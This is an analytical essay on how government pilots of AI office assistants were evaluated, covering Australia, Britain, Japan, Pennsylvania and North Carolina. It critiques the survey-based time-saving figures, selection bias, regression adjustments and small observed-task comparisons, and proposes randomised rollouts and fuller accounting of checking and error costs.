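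Even with volunteers, use fell well short of expectations. Before the trial, 6% expected Copilot to be of little or no use in their work, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government*. Afterwards, 59% said it had helped with little or none of their weekly workload, which the survey defined as a quarter or less. Only 22% used it four or five times a week or more. Of the 100 people who answered both surveys, none had a negative view of Copilot at the start and 21 did at the end. Participants complained of invented content, poor results on complex tasks and prompts that were hard to get right.

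These disappointing results are probably still somewhat too favorable. The Australian Treasury evaluators suspected that people who found Copilot unhelpful were less likely to respond, and the trial's coordinators told them that dissatisfied participants had stopped engaging with it.

The short surveys don't clearly show whether Copilot use declined. The share of respondents using it less than once a week, or never, rose from 24% in the second survey to 40% in the fifth, and the evaluators took this as a sign of declining use. But replies fell from 131 to 68 over the same period. The number of infrequent users who replied went from about 31 to 27, while the number of frequent users fell from about 100 to 41. The missing frequent users may have started using Copilot less, or they may have just stopped answering the surveys. Following the same people throughout, or reading the system's usage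 logs, would have shown which.

The pilot may also have understated Copilot's benefits. A Microsoft representative told the project team that people need up to 12 weeks to learn to use Copilot effectively, nearly the length of the trial. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but participants reported becoming more competent, and many asked for training that the project had no money to provide.

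The best-known figure from the evaluation is a break-even point. The evaluators estimated that a mid-level official would need to move about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value tasks to offset the cost of a licence. The evaluation did not measure time saved, so it does not show whether participants reached that point.

The 13 minutes is also an average over all licence-holders, including those who never open Copilot. If 40% of them gain nothing, the other 60% have to redirect nearly 22 minutes a week each. A department that extends licences from volunteers to all its staff should expect a larger share of idle licences than in the pilot, so each person who does use Copilot would have to redirect more time.

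### How the Department for Work and Pensions built a comparison

DWP ran its trial from October 2024 to March 2025. It gave out the 3,549 licences first come, first served, often after a manager or colleague had nominated the recipient. All the participants worked in corporate roles, and Jobcentre staff and other frontline colleagues had no access.

DWP invited every licence-holder to answer a survey in February 2025, and 1,716 (48%) replied. For its comparison group, it invited 9,300 staff without licences in March, choosing them at random within each grade and business area so that the sample would resemble the licence-holders in both respects. Of these, 2,535 (27%) replied. Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks and how satisfied they were with their jobs and with the quality of their work.

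The two groups still differed, so the evaluators adjusted for the differences with regression, a method for estimating how an outcome varies with several factors at once. In simplified form, the model is:

outcome = a + b × (has Copilot) + c × (grade, age, job and other characteristics) + unexplained variation

"Has Copilot" is 1 for a licence-holder and 0 for anyone else, so *b* is the estimated effect of Copilot when comparing people who are alike on everything in the second bracket. The evaluators estimated the three outcomes together because someone who saves time may also enjoy the job more. This can make the estimates more precise, but it doesn't correct for bias from who got a licence. The evaluators fixed their analysis plan before collecting any data and set a stricter threshold for statistical significance because they were running eleven tests. These steps make it much less likely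 that they picked out a result that arose by chance.

The adjusted estimates were a saving of 19 minutes a day and, on seven-point scales, rises of 0.56 points in job satisfaction and 0.49 points in satisfaction with the quality of work. Users were more positive when asked directly, with about 90% saying Copilot saved them time, 73% that it had improved the quality of their work and 65% that they felt more fulfilled.

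The 19-minute estimate depends heavily on adjusting for interest in AI. Without any adjustment, the estimate is 10 minutes. Adjusting for business area, grade, gender, age, type of job and health condition raises it to 11. Adding interest in AI raises it to 19, and adding experience with AI tools leaves it there. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance in who was sampled, runs from 9 to 14 minutes before interest in AI is added and from 17 to 22 after. These ranges don't overlap, so adjusting for interest matters more than sampling error.

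There is a good case for adjusting for interest in Copilot, which was by far the biggest difference between the groups, well ahead of grade or type of job. DWP suggests that enthusiasts may spend longer on some tasks to begin with, perhaps because they like refining an email or trying out a new way to search. If so, comparing enthusiastic users with less enthusiastic non-users would understate the time saved.

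DWP measured interest in Copilot only retrospectively, asking people in February and March 2025 how interested they had been when they first heard about it. DWP acknowledges that using the tool may have influenced their answers. Suppose very interested staff normally spend 60 minutes on a task and moderately interested staff spend 50. A moderately interested official gets Copilot, cuts the task to 40 minutes and is so pleased that they remember having been very interested from the start. The model then compares that official with non-users who take 60 minutes, and estimates a saving of 20 minutes when the real saving was 10. Asking about interest before anyone received a licence would have avoided this problem.

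The 19 minutes is DWP's average across the eight tasks, not a daily total. The estimates for individual tasks range from 9 minutes a day for transcribing or summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information, and they add up to 155 minutes a day, which is hard to believe. It is also hard to believe that the saving on scheduling meetings, estimated at 19 minutes a day, is about twice the saving on meeting notes, since notes were among the uses that interviewees mentioned most. Non-users may spend little time on notes, which would leave little to save. But the groups may also have differed in how much of this work they did, or in how they estimated it, for reasons unrelated to Copilot.

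Statistical adjustment can only account for characteristics that evaluators have measured well. It cannot correct for managers nominating their most capable staff, for participants' motivation, or for jobs that were about to become more interesting. DWP says that self-selection may have led it to overestimate the benefits, and that people who wanted to keep Copilot had a reason to answer favourably. The same questionnaire also asked users how interested they were in extending their licences beyond the end of March, which made this incentive obvious.

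Still, DWP's comparison is better evidence than a survey of users alone. The estimates for time and satisfaction are positive in all nine versions of the model. The evaluators published every version, so readers can see that the headline saving nearly doubles at one step. A cautious reading is that licence-holders reported spending less time on these tasks than similar colleagues did, but the size of the difference is uncertain because of the study's design.

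### Drawing lots for the order of licences

When there are more applicants than licences, a department can easily avoid most of these problems by giving out the licences in random order. Suppose 600 people apply for 200 licences. The department surveys all 600, then puts their names in random order. The first 200 receive the assistant in January, the next 200 in April and the last 200 in July. Until April, the 400 people still waiting are a comparison group who also applied and differ from the first 200 only by chance. Until July, the last 200 can be compared with both earlier groups.

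Four hundred people will have to wait for a licence whatever the department does, so handing licences out in random order takes none away and adds only the work of running the draw and some extra surveys. It is also arguably fairer than first come, first served, which favours people who read their email promptly or have an enthusiastic manager. Because both groups work during the same weeks, a budget, a software update or a simplified form affects them alike.

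Australia's trial already had a staggered start, with licences arriving over three months, but some agencies held theirs back until they had finished their security assessments. An agency that finishes early may also have better technology and keener managers, so comparing early starters with late ones would have reintroduced selection bias. Once an agency had finished its checks, drawing lots to decide which of its staff started first would have avoided this. The Australian Centre for Evaluation, which evaluated the Treasury's pilot, had the expertise to do so. It has completed two randomised trials on other subjects and is delivering or supporting six more.

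It advised the Treasury to start any future rollout with a small group and expand it in phases. It also suggested giving priority to staff who could show a likely benefit and to those facing barriers of access or inclusion. The department could still use a lottery while following this advice. For example, it can give a licence straight away to an employee with dyslexia who needs one, leave that person out of the comparison, and limit the draw to people in jobs where the assistant is likely to help.

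After a lottery assigns the licences, evaluators must keep everyone in their assigned group. If they drop the licence-holders who never opened Copilot, they are again comparing enthusiasts with everyone else. A lottery doesn't ensure that people answer surveys, so evaluators should also try equally hard to get replies from both groups, or rely on records that don't require a reply, such as usage logs and completed cases.

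A lottery among applicants produces no evidence about staff who didn't apply. To learn about them, a department has to offer some licences to staff chosen at random from the whole workforce, and it needs a comparison group from that same workforce. The Department for Business and Trade offered 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff and gave the rest to volunteers.

The assistant may also affect people who are still waiting for access to it. One DWP user said Copilot had saved colleagues time because the user no longer had to ask them for help. If those colleagues are in the comparison group, their gain makes the assistant's effect look smaller. Randomly assigning whole teams instead of individuals reduces this problem, but the pilot then needs more people to detect the same effect.

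Access to other tools can change what a comparison measures. DWP gave all its staff the free version of Copilot in April 2025, just after its trial. If some applicants had still been waiting for the paid version, the evaluators could have compared it with the free one, which would probably be more useful to anyone deciding whether to renew the licences. Evaluators need to collect their comparison data, including samples of finished work from both groups, before the last applicants get the tool, because no comparison group remains after that.

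## Measuring time saved

Headline figures such as "26 minutes a day" usually come from surveys. Near the end of a pilot, evaluators ask participants how much time the AI assistant saves them in a typical day or week, and participants pick a range from a list. The evaluators convert each range to a single number, usually its midpoint, and average the results. They, or whoever writes the press release, may then multiply the average by the number of working days in a year or the number of staff.

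Evaluators' choices can change the measured time saving even if nobody works faster or slower. Evaluators decide whether to ask about every working day or only the days when people used the assistant, whether to let people answer that they lost time, and whose answers to include in the average.

### Japan's 1.83 hours a week

Japan's Digital Agency has published enough detail for outsiders to redo its calculation. Between 21 August and 18 September 2026, it surveyed government staff about Gennai, the government's AI platform, and 6,439 people replied, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026), a Japanese news report. Only the 3,078 who used Gennai at least once a week got the questions about time and satisfaction. They reported how their weekly hours had changed on the work they used it for:

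| Change in weekly working time | Share of weekly users | Assumed saving (hours) | Contribution to the average (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by 10 hours or more | 3.2% | 10 | 0.320 |
| Cut by 5 to 10 hours | 5.2% | 7.5 | 0.390 |
| Cut by 3 to 5 hours | 10.9% | 4 | 0.436 |
| Cut by 1 to 3 hours | 35.1% | 2 | 0.702 |
| Changed by less than an hour | 34.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Don't know | 10.2% | 0 | 0 |
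| Rose by 1 to 3 hours | 0.6% | −2 | −0.012 |
| Rose by 3 hours or more | 0.1% | −3 | −0.003 |
| Average | | | 1.833 |

That is about 110 minutes a week, or 22 minutes per working day. To keep the estimate cautious, the agency let people report lost time, counted "don't know" as no saving, and assumed that nobody saved more than ten hours.

The 8.4% of users who reported saving five hours or more still account for 39% of the average. The average also depends on where users fell within the wide ranges they reported. It would be about 1.2 hours if everyone who reported saving time had saved the minimum for their range, and about 2.4 hours if they had saved the maximum, with the top group left at ten hours.

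The estimate depends just as much on who is included. The other 3,361 respondents hardly used Gennai, had never used it or had not registered. If they saved nothing, the average across all respondents was 53 minutes a week. For the 180,000 staff the government wants to reach, that would be about 158,000 hours a week, compared with about 330,000 using the average for weekly users. Even the lower figure depends on respondents resembling the rest of the workforce, which the survey can't establish.

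The satisfaction figure has the same limitation because it covers only weekly users. Of these, 71.7% were satisfied, including 16.0% who were very satisfied. AiSeek's English summary, *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026), presents the figure as a share of all respondents, a group more than twice as large.

Asking staff how many hours they saved misses some benefits. One respondent said staff were now writing guidelines in about three months, a job that had taken contractors six months to a year. The government may have saved a lot of money, but its own staff probably spent more time on the guidelines than before.

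### Britain's 26 minutes a day

In Britain's cross-government Copilot trial, the Government Digital Service's survey received 7,115 replies, equal to about 36% of the 20,000 licences. Respondents estimated the time they saved on an average day by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators used the midpoint of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes, which gave an average of 26 minutes a day. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported saving over half an hour.

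Some secondary accounts wrongly attribute the 26 minutes to the Department for Business and Trade, which was only one of the organisations taking part.

Counting the top range as 60 minutes was cautious, but respondents had no way to report lost time. Someone who spent an extra ten minutes a day correcting Copilot's drafts could only choose "none or less than 5 minutes". Using the midpoint of that range would count the ten-minute loss as a saving of two and a half minutes.

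The Government Digital Service says that saving 26 minutes a day would add up to 13 days over a working year. That is right for about 220 working days of 7.4 hours each, but only if people save 26 minutes on every one of them. In the survey, 39% of respondents used Copilot several times a day and another 43% used it at least several times a week. Someone in the second group may have reported the time they saved on a day when they used Copilot, in which case the calculation would also count that saving on days when they didn't.

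Extending the average to all 20,000 licence-holders also assumes that people who did not answer the survey saved as much time as those who did. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, but in any 30-day period about 20% of licence-holders did not use it. If that 20% saved nothing and everyone else saved as much as the users who replied, the average per licence was about 21 minutes. At the extreme, if only respondents saved time, it was about 9 minutes. Across the trial, an average of 26 minutes would equal the working time of about 1,170 full-time staff, while 9 minutes would equal that of about 420.

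A wider rollout might well have a lower average. The professions and departments least familiar and confident with AI reported smaller savings, and policy teams found that Copilot struggled with nuance and with sources that disagreed. The savings reported for particular tasks don't help to check the total. Respondents reported 24 minutes for drafting documents, 19 for creating presentations and 9 for scheduling meetings. These three alone add up to 52 minutes, twice the daily average.

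Respondents gave Copilot 7.7 out of 10 for satisfaction and 8.2 for how likely they were to recommend it. While 82% would not want to go back to working without it, only 63% thought their productivity would fall if they lost it. At least 19% therefore wanted to keep Copilot but did not expect to be less productive without it. They may have had other good reasons, such as finding their work less tedious, so a high satisfaction score is weak evidence of time saved.

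### Pennsylvania's 95 minutes and North Carolina's range

Pennsylvania reported a much larger saving from a much smaller pilot. It gave ChatGPT to 175 volunteers in 14 agencies, and 136 of them provided feedback over the year. About 85% described their experience as positive. In an exit survey, participants estimated that, on average, they spent 35 minutes a day using ChatGPT and saved 95 minutes.

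If the 95 minutes is the saving after subtracting the 35 minutes spent using ChatGPT, staff did 130 minutes of work in 35 minutes, or 3.7 times as fast. If participants meant that the work would have taken 95 minutes without ChatGPT, they did it 2.7 times as fast and saved only 60 minutes.

Speeds like these are plausible for some tasks. In 58% of the uses that participants found most helpful, ChatGPT cut the working time to under 15 minutes. But participants had to edit the results even in those uses, and they probably did some of that editing outside ChatGPT. If they spent another 30 minutes a day editing there and left that time out of both estimates, then on the first reading, 130 minutes of work would take 65. The saving would be 65 minutes, and staff would be working twice as fast.

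The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania also does not specify, where it reports the "average daily minutes" saved, whether the average covers all working days or only days when people used ChatGPT. Saving 95 minutes every working day comes to nearly eight hours a week, about a fifth of a full-time job. But almost half of the participants (48%) were "sporadic, general users", who turned to ChatGPT as needed. A person who used it two days a week and saved 95 minutes each time would have averaged 38 minutes per working day.

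Non-response makes the figure even less certain. Only 4% of participants described themselves as non-users in the exit survey, which the Commonwealth calls a likely underestimate. If the 39 participants who gave no feedback saved no time, the average across all 175 would be 74 minutes, even if all the other 136 answered the question about time.

The North Carolina Treasurer's office modelled its pilot on Pennsylvania's and ran it from March to June 2025. Thirty-six employees gave feedback. In *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), the office reports that 85% had a positive experience and that time savings grew from 15–30 minutes a day to "30–60+ minutes" by the end. The report calls the final figure an average, but it is a range with no upper limit.

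The office attributes the increase to participants becoming more proficient. That is plausible, but a second group of 17 employees joined the original 19 partway through, so the early and late answers may come from different people, as in Australia's surveys. North Carolina's report also includes a "pilot participant comment" that appears word for word in Pennsylvania's, so some of the text may be left over from the template. I would be cautious about treating North Carolina's report as independent confirmation of Pennsylvania's results.

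### How well people estimate their own savings

To estimate time saved, participants have to compare how long a task took with how long it would have taken without the assistant. They can only guess the second number, often without any records to go on. One participant in North Carolina had not recorded time per task before starting to use AI.

Controlled trials can compare people's estimates of the time AI saves them with measured times. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked 16 experienced software developers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. A survey of these developers would have wrongly reported a substantial time saving.

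That slowdown is out of date as a measure of the tools. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that newer tools were probably making developers faster, but the effect was hard to measure because many developers were by then unwilling to do some tasks without AI. The finding about people's judgement may hold for longer, because a better model does not improve its users' memory of how long tasks used to take.

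People can also underestimate the benefit. In a 2023 trial, Sida Peng and colleagues, most of whom worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, gave 95 programmers the same task. Those given GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished in 56% less time than the rest, but participants estimated the gain at 35% on average. Evaluators therefore can't correct a survey by subtracting a standard amount for optimism.

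Both trials involved programmers, so their results may not apply to office work. A department can check by timing a few dozen of its own staff on similar tasks with and without the assistant. This is easier when the claimed saving is for a specific task, like the Home Office's 23 minutes per asylum case, than when it is for a whole day of emails, meetings and drafting.

### The time that headlines leave out

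Even an accurate estimate of drafting time would leave out much of the work. Staff also have to check the output and correct it. Colleagues may have to redo parts of it, and somebody may have to deal with errors that come to light months later. The full calculation is:

net time saved = total time without the assistant − total time with it

In each case, the total is:

drafting or prompting + checking + correcting + colleagues' rework + (share of work with an error found later × time to fix each error)

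Suppose a benefits official normally takes 60 minutes to read a file and write a decision letter. With an AI assistant, the official spends 5 minutes getting a draft, 15 checking it against the file and 8 correcting it. As in the earlier example, 10% of drafts contain an error and staff miss 30% of those errors, so 3% of letters go out with an error. Letters written by hand contain an error 1% of the time. Each error is eventually discovered and takes 300 minutes of staff time to fix.

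| Minutes per letter | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting or prompting | 60 | 5 |
| Checking | 0 | 15 |
| Correcting | 0 | 8 |
| Colleagues' rework | 2 | 4 |
| Fixing errors found later | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 65 | 41 |

An official will report saving 55 minutes if they think only about drafting, or 32 minutes if they also remember the time spent checking and correcting, while the department as a whole saves 24 minutes.

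If the official stops checking, all of the assistant's errors go out. Then 10% of letters contain an error, and fixing them takes an average of 30 minutes per letter. If colleagues' rework stays the same, the total falls to 39 minutes and the net saving rises to 26. By this measure, the department is slightly better off when nobody checks the letters, even though more than three times as many families receive a wrong one. The formula includes the staff time needed to fix a mistake, but not the rent a family couldn't pay in the meantime. Evaluators therefore need to report the error rate alongside even a carefully calculated net time.

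The published pilots suggest that users often lose time in these hidden ways, but they don't show how much. Of Gennai's 3,078 weekly users, 627 said they had to spend effort correcting outputs before they could use them, and 949 had encountered answers with low accuracy or reliability. These users may have differed in whether they subtracted correction time from their estimates of time saved. In Pennsylvania, one participant gave up on getting ChatGPT to extract text from a PDF and did the job by hand. A question about time saved could easily miss the time lost on the failed attempt.

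Checking ChatGPT's output can cancel out the time it saves. A North Carolina participant said that comparing two documents took 20 seconds with ChatGPT instead of 20 minutes. But another comment in the same report described the changes it found as "correct—but not always complete". To be sure of finding every change, an auditor has to compare the documents again, which takes the original 20 minutes. ChatGPT therefore saves time only if the auditor can accept missing a few changes or has a quicker way to find them, such as ordinary document-comparison software.

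Extra work for colleagues is harder to see in a survey because the respondent isn't the one doing it. One Gennai respondent worried that work was moving from staff who couldn't or wouldn't use AI to those who could. Those handing off work might save time while their colleagues' workloads grew. Errors discovered after a three-month pilot has ended won't appear in its survey. The formula also needs a separate correction for outputs that nobody used and for extra tasks that staff took on only because the assistant made them easy.

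### When a rough estimate is enough

It is still worth asking people how much time they save. Surveys are cheap, and the Government Digital Service could never have timed 7,115 people at work. The answers can also be accurate enough for a decision about licences, since saving an hour or so a month covers the cost of one. Even on the most pessimistic reading of the British survey, each licence saved 9 minutes a day, or nearly three hours a month. If respondents had also claimed twice what they really saved, the true saving of about an hour and a half would probably still be enough. A more precise estimate would not change that decision, though accounting for checking and later errors might.

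Satisfaction is useful to measure because staff who dislike a tool tend to stop using it, and then it saves them no time. In the British trial, the professions with the lowest satisfaction scores also reported saving the least time. But respondents gave both answers in the same survey, so they may have been dissatisfied because Copilot had saved them little time. A department could test whether satisfaction predicts later use by comparing survey answers with usage logs from six months later.

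Surveys can also show why people don't use an assistant, which usage logs don't record. Of the 3,361 respondents who rarely or never used Gennai, 1,166 said they didn't know how and 994 said they regularly used another AI service. Training might help the first group, but the second may prefer a different product.

The Digital Agency plans to train infrequent users and run a second survey around January 2027. If it again averages only the answers of weekly users, successful training could make the results look worse. For example, if 1,000 new weekly users joined the original 3,078 and saved half an hour each, total time saved would rise by 9%, but the average would fall from 1.83 hours to 1.5.

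## Checking what staff say against marked work

In its evaluation of Microsoft 365 Copilot, published in August 2025, the Department for Business and Trade asked staff how much time they had saved and corrected their estimates for wasted and unnecessary work. The evaluators also watched a few people do set tasks, and a colleague marked the results blind.

### Who took part

The department had 1,000 licences for October to December 2024. About 70% went to volunteers, and the evaluators gave the rest to staff they picked at random within each grade and part of the department.

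In November, the evaluators asked licence-holders to keep a week-long diary of every task they used Copilot for. For each task, participants recorded the hours it took, the hours they thought it would have taken without Copilot, whether they used the output, and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence. People keeping a diary only have to remember tasks from that week, instead of judging a typical day over three months, but the time without Copilot is still a guess.

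The evaluators received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%. The diaries covered 1,424 tasks. The evaluators also interviewed 19 people, 13 with licences and six without. Another 11 people took part in the observed tasks.

Giving some licences to randomly chosen staff did less to balance the sample than it could have, because volunteers returned 82% of the usable diaries. If exactly 70% of licences went to volunteers and 30% to randomly chosen staff, about 35% of the volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with 18% of the others. Volunteers had to agree to take part in the evaluation to get a licence, which probably explains some of the gap.

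The evaluators noticed the imbalance but did not reweight the results, because the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. This is weak reassurance, since only about 54 diaries came from randomly chosen staff, and those who returned one may have been the keenest of that group. The evaluators also list tests comparing the two groups on satisfaction, training and number of tasks, but none on time saved.

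### Subtracting wasted and unnecessary work

The time correction has three steps:

1. Subtract the time the task took with Copilot from the participant's estimate of the time without it.
2. If the participant did not use Copilot's output, replace that saving with a loss equal to the time the task took.
3. If the participant did the task only because they had Copilot, record the same loss.

Suppose three officials each spend an hour analysing data with Copilot, and each thinks it would have taken three hours without it. The average saving is two hours. But if one of them threw the output away, that official lost an hour instead of saving two, and the average falls to one hour. If another would never have done the analysis without Copilot, that official's hour also counts as a loss, and the average falls to zero.

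The correction made a large difference to some of the real results:

| Task | Diary entries | Hours saved, uncorrected | After correcting for unused outputs | After also correcting for extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 114 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 45 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 233 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 47 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
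| Editing documents | 92 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Writing emails | 165 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 78 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Generating images | 22 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 14 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Data analysis looked like one of the best uses of Copilot only when the evaluators included analyses that staff would not otherwise have done. Excluding such extra work hardly changed the results for drafting, presumably because officials have to write briefings with or without Copilot.

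The uncorrected figure for images is close to meaningless. Participants estimated that an image would have taken them 1.5 hours longer without Copilot, but many would not have made one without it, or did not use the one they got. Civil Service World reported that staff generating images "spent longer than they would have otherwise". That is correct for the total time, but readers could easily take it to mean that Copilot is slow at making images.

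Multiplying each average by its number of diary entries gives a rough total. Across the tasks for which the department published all three figures, participants claimed to have saved about 1,390 hours, which the correction reduces to about 600. Most of the reduction comes from the extra tasks rather than the unused outputs. A survey that only asks participants how much time Copilot saved them can't correct for either.

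The corrected total is about two hours per diary, or 24 minutes per working day. This is close to the 26 minutes in the cross-government trial, although Hill contrasted the two pilots. The agreement is partly luck, because the cross-government survey did not correct for wasted work.

The correction is probably too harsh in some cases. Participants reported how long it took "to complete this task". An official who spent 20 minutes on a Copilot draft, abandoned it and wrote the document by hand in an hour might reasonably have answered 80 minutes. The correction would count all 80 minutes as lost, although Copilot had wasted only 20. It also leaves out the value of extra work. If an official used Copilot to look for a pattern in complaints that nobody had had time to study, and found one, the evaluators would have counted all the time spent as lost. That makes sense for measuring whether staff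 gained free time, but not for judging whether the department got something useful.

In other ways the correction is too lenient, because it leaves out colleagues' rework and errors that came to light later.

The reported savings were also uneven. On the department's chart of the uncorrected data, the results for every task centre near zero, and most of the extreme values are positive. A few very large reported savings therefore pulled the averages well above what a typical use of Copilot saved. The evaluators checked extreme entries against participants' comments and removed those that looked like mistakes, such as minutes entered as hours. These checks mattered a lot for the rarer tasks. Scheduling had only 14 entries, so one person typing "30" for 30 minutes in a field for hours could move the average by about two hours.

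### Eleven people at work

Between 24 February and 5 March 2025, two researchers watched over video call as 11 people did fictional office tasks. Six had Copilot and five did not. The five came from a list the diary-keepers had given of colleagues in similar jobs and grades.

Each person did one of two pairs of tasks. Some analysed an Excel dataset and presented the results on a slide for senior staff. The others summarised the similarities and differences between two reports, then wrote a short email about them. The researchers timed the work from recordings. Each researcher ran one type of session and marked the anonymised work from the other type, without knowing who had used Copilot. The mark scheme ran from 1 to 5. Accuracy meant answering the questions correctly, while quality covered formatting, tone and presentation.

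| Task | People with and without Copilot | Accuracy with | Accuracy without | Quality with | Quality without | Time with | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel analysis | 3 and 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| Slide | 3 and 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10:47 | 18:30 |
| Report summary | 3 and 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Email | 3 and 2 | 4.3 | 4 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 7:30 | 7:43 |

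Times are in minutes and seconds.

The slide result is the most worrying for anyone relying on time savings alone. People with Copilot finished nearly eight minutes sooner, but their slides scored 1.5 for accuracy, while everyone without it got full marks. In Excel, Copilot users were both slower and less accurate, but on report summaries they finished 29 minutes sooner and did better work. Staff also make plenty of mistakes without Copilot, scoring only 2.5 for accuracy on those summaries.

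These results come from very few people. Even if Copilot made no difference, all three people with it would outscore all three without it one time in 20 by chance, and one group, with or without Copilot, would completely outscore the other one time in ten. With three people against two, the chance of one group completely outscoring the other rises to one in five. The department made 12 such comparisons (accuracy, quality and time on each of four tasks), so one or two results like this would not be surprising. The tasks also came in pairs, so one weak participant could lower the scores on both the Excel analysis and the slide.

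Some of the Copilot averages may come from only two users. The average mark was 1.5 for Excel accuracy, Excel quality and slide accuracy, which is impossible with three whole-number marks. The markers either gave half marks or scored only two of the three Copilot users on these measures, and the evaluators don't explain which.

The researchers also did not assign Copilot at random. They tried to match people on grade and type of job, but one group could still have been better at Excel. They left out people with health conditions that affected their daily work, to avoid unfair comparisons. The tasks therefore provide no evidence about whether Copilot improved the work of neurodiverse staff, who were among the people most satisfied with it.

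The sessions are enough to show where a proper test is needed. A department that saw these slide scores should not recommend Copilot for slides until it has tested more people, but it can't conclude that Copilot makes slides 3.5 points worse. If individual scores typically vary by about one point, evaluators need about 17 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, and about 64 in each group for a half-point difference. The smaller test would take 34 one-hour sessions, which a department with 1,000 licences could manage.

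### Did the marker really not know?

Following department policy, some of the Copilot users added a standard AI disclaimer to their work. A marker who saw the disclaimer would have known which group the work came from. The evaluators say they anonymised the work, but they don't say whether they removed the disclaimers.

A marker who found "analyze" in a summary might also guess that it was written with Copilot, because diary-keepers often had to change its American spellings to British ones. Evaluators can remove disclaimers and standardise spelling before marking. They can also ask the marker to guess which pieces involved the assistant. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the marking wasn't really blind.

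### Do the sessions confirm the diaries?

The department's evaluators conclude that the observed tasks showed trends similar to those in the diaries, and that bias therefore had little effect on the time savings. But in their results they report conflicts on two of the four tasks, Excel and slides.

The diary and session results for slides may conflict because the evaluators compared the wrong figures. They set the eight minutes saved in the sessions against the corrected diary figure of zero. But everyone in a session had to hand in a slide, so nobody could discard the output or do an unnecessary task. The fair comparison is with the uncorrected diary figure of 0.8 hours, which is also a saving. For Excel, using the uncorrected figure makes the conflict worse. Diary-keepers reported saving two hours per analysis, while Copilot users in the sessions took over four minutes longer than their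 colleagues.

The email results agree less than the evaluators suggest. They describe both savings as extremely small, but the average saving was 0.2 hours (about 12 minutes) in the diaries and 13 seconds in the sessions. People without Copilot took less than eight minutes to write the whole email in the sessions. Real emails may take much longer than the fictional one, or staff may have overestimated how long their emails take to write.

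*Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), published before the results, described the observed tasks as a way to verify the time savings. The sessions were poorly suited to this, because timing one person on a fictional task doesn't show whether another person's diary gave the right estimate for a real task. A better check would have been to ask each participant at the end of the session how much time Copilot had saved them, then compare the answer with the measured difference between the groups. METR's trial with programmers included a similar question, and adding one here would have lengthened each session by about a minute.

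The researchers could also have asked each person to do two similar tasks, one with Copilot and one without, in random order. Comparing each person's two results would have made differences in skill matter much less.

### What users noticed, and how long they checked

The evaluators asked diary-keepers whether they had ever "encountered any false or misleading information presented as fact" while using Copilot. Of the 300 respondents, 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% were unsure. Another 22% gave no answer, and 3% had not used Copilot.

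The 22% is a share of people, so it doesn't measure how many outputs contained a fabrication. The 43% is even harder to interpret, because some of those respondents may have used Copilot only to polish the tone of their own emails, where fabrications are less likely, and others may have believed false statements. The question also did not cover omissions, so a respondent whose meeting summary left out the main decision could truthfully answer no.

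The department concluded from the diaries and interviews that Copilot's outputs were mostly accurate, but users' recollections can't establish that. The marked work is better evidence, and its results were mixed. Outputs scored 4 or more for accuracy on two tasks and 1.5 on the other two.

The evaluators also asked how long people spent on quality assurance (checking the output) compared with doing the task without Copilot. People reported spending less time in 51% of entries for email, 48% for meeting notes and 45% for proofreading. They reported spending more time in 30% of entries for presentations and 29% for code reviews.

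The wording of this question is uncertain. The list of diary questions asks participants to compare their checking time with doing the task "without" Copilot, but the note under the results chart says "with", which would mean comparing a task done with Copilot to itself. The note is probably a misprint, because the evaluators interpret the answers as if the question said "without". If participants did see "with", some may have given the opposite answer to the one they meant. Anyone reusing the question should also separate "not comparable" from "did not check", which the published chart combines. The evaluators asked directly whether people had checked each output but did not publish those answers separately.

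Even with the right wording, less checking could be good or bad. Suppose an official usually spends three minutes checking an email before sending it, but only one minute when Copilot has drafted it. If Copilot makes fewer mistakes than the official does, one minute may be enough. But the official may be checking less because the email looks finished, and may miss a wrong date. The official would report spending less time in either case, so evaluators have to look at the emails that were sent. In the sessions, emails written with Copilot scored slightly higher for accuracy, which is mildly reassuring, but the result is based on five people.

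There is even less evidence on meeting notes. They were the most common use in the diaries, with 234 of the 1,424 entries, and people often checked them less. The evaluators left them out of the observed tasks because they thought their method could not feasibly test them. One way to test them would be to play the same 20-minute recorded meeting to everyone, let half of them use Copilot, and mark all the notes against a list of the decisions and actions agreed.

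Some interviewees said they might not check an output thoroughly if they weren't going to share it. That is reasonable for a list of ideas, but riskier for a private summary of a long report. An official who relies on the summary when advising a minister can pass on its mistakes without sharing the summary itself.

### The productivity headline

The trial's evaluators wrote that they had no robust evidence that time savings were leading to higher productivity, and that they had collected only limited data on the question because it was not a key aim. Civil Service World reported in its headline that the trial had found "no productivity improvement", which readers could easily take to mean that the department had measured productivity and found it unchanged.

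The misunderstanding is partly the department's fault. The evaluation's opening summary gives the finding without the explanation about limited data, which appears much later. The evaluators also listed productivity as one of their three main themes, although the questions under that heading were about time savings and extra work.

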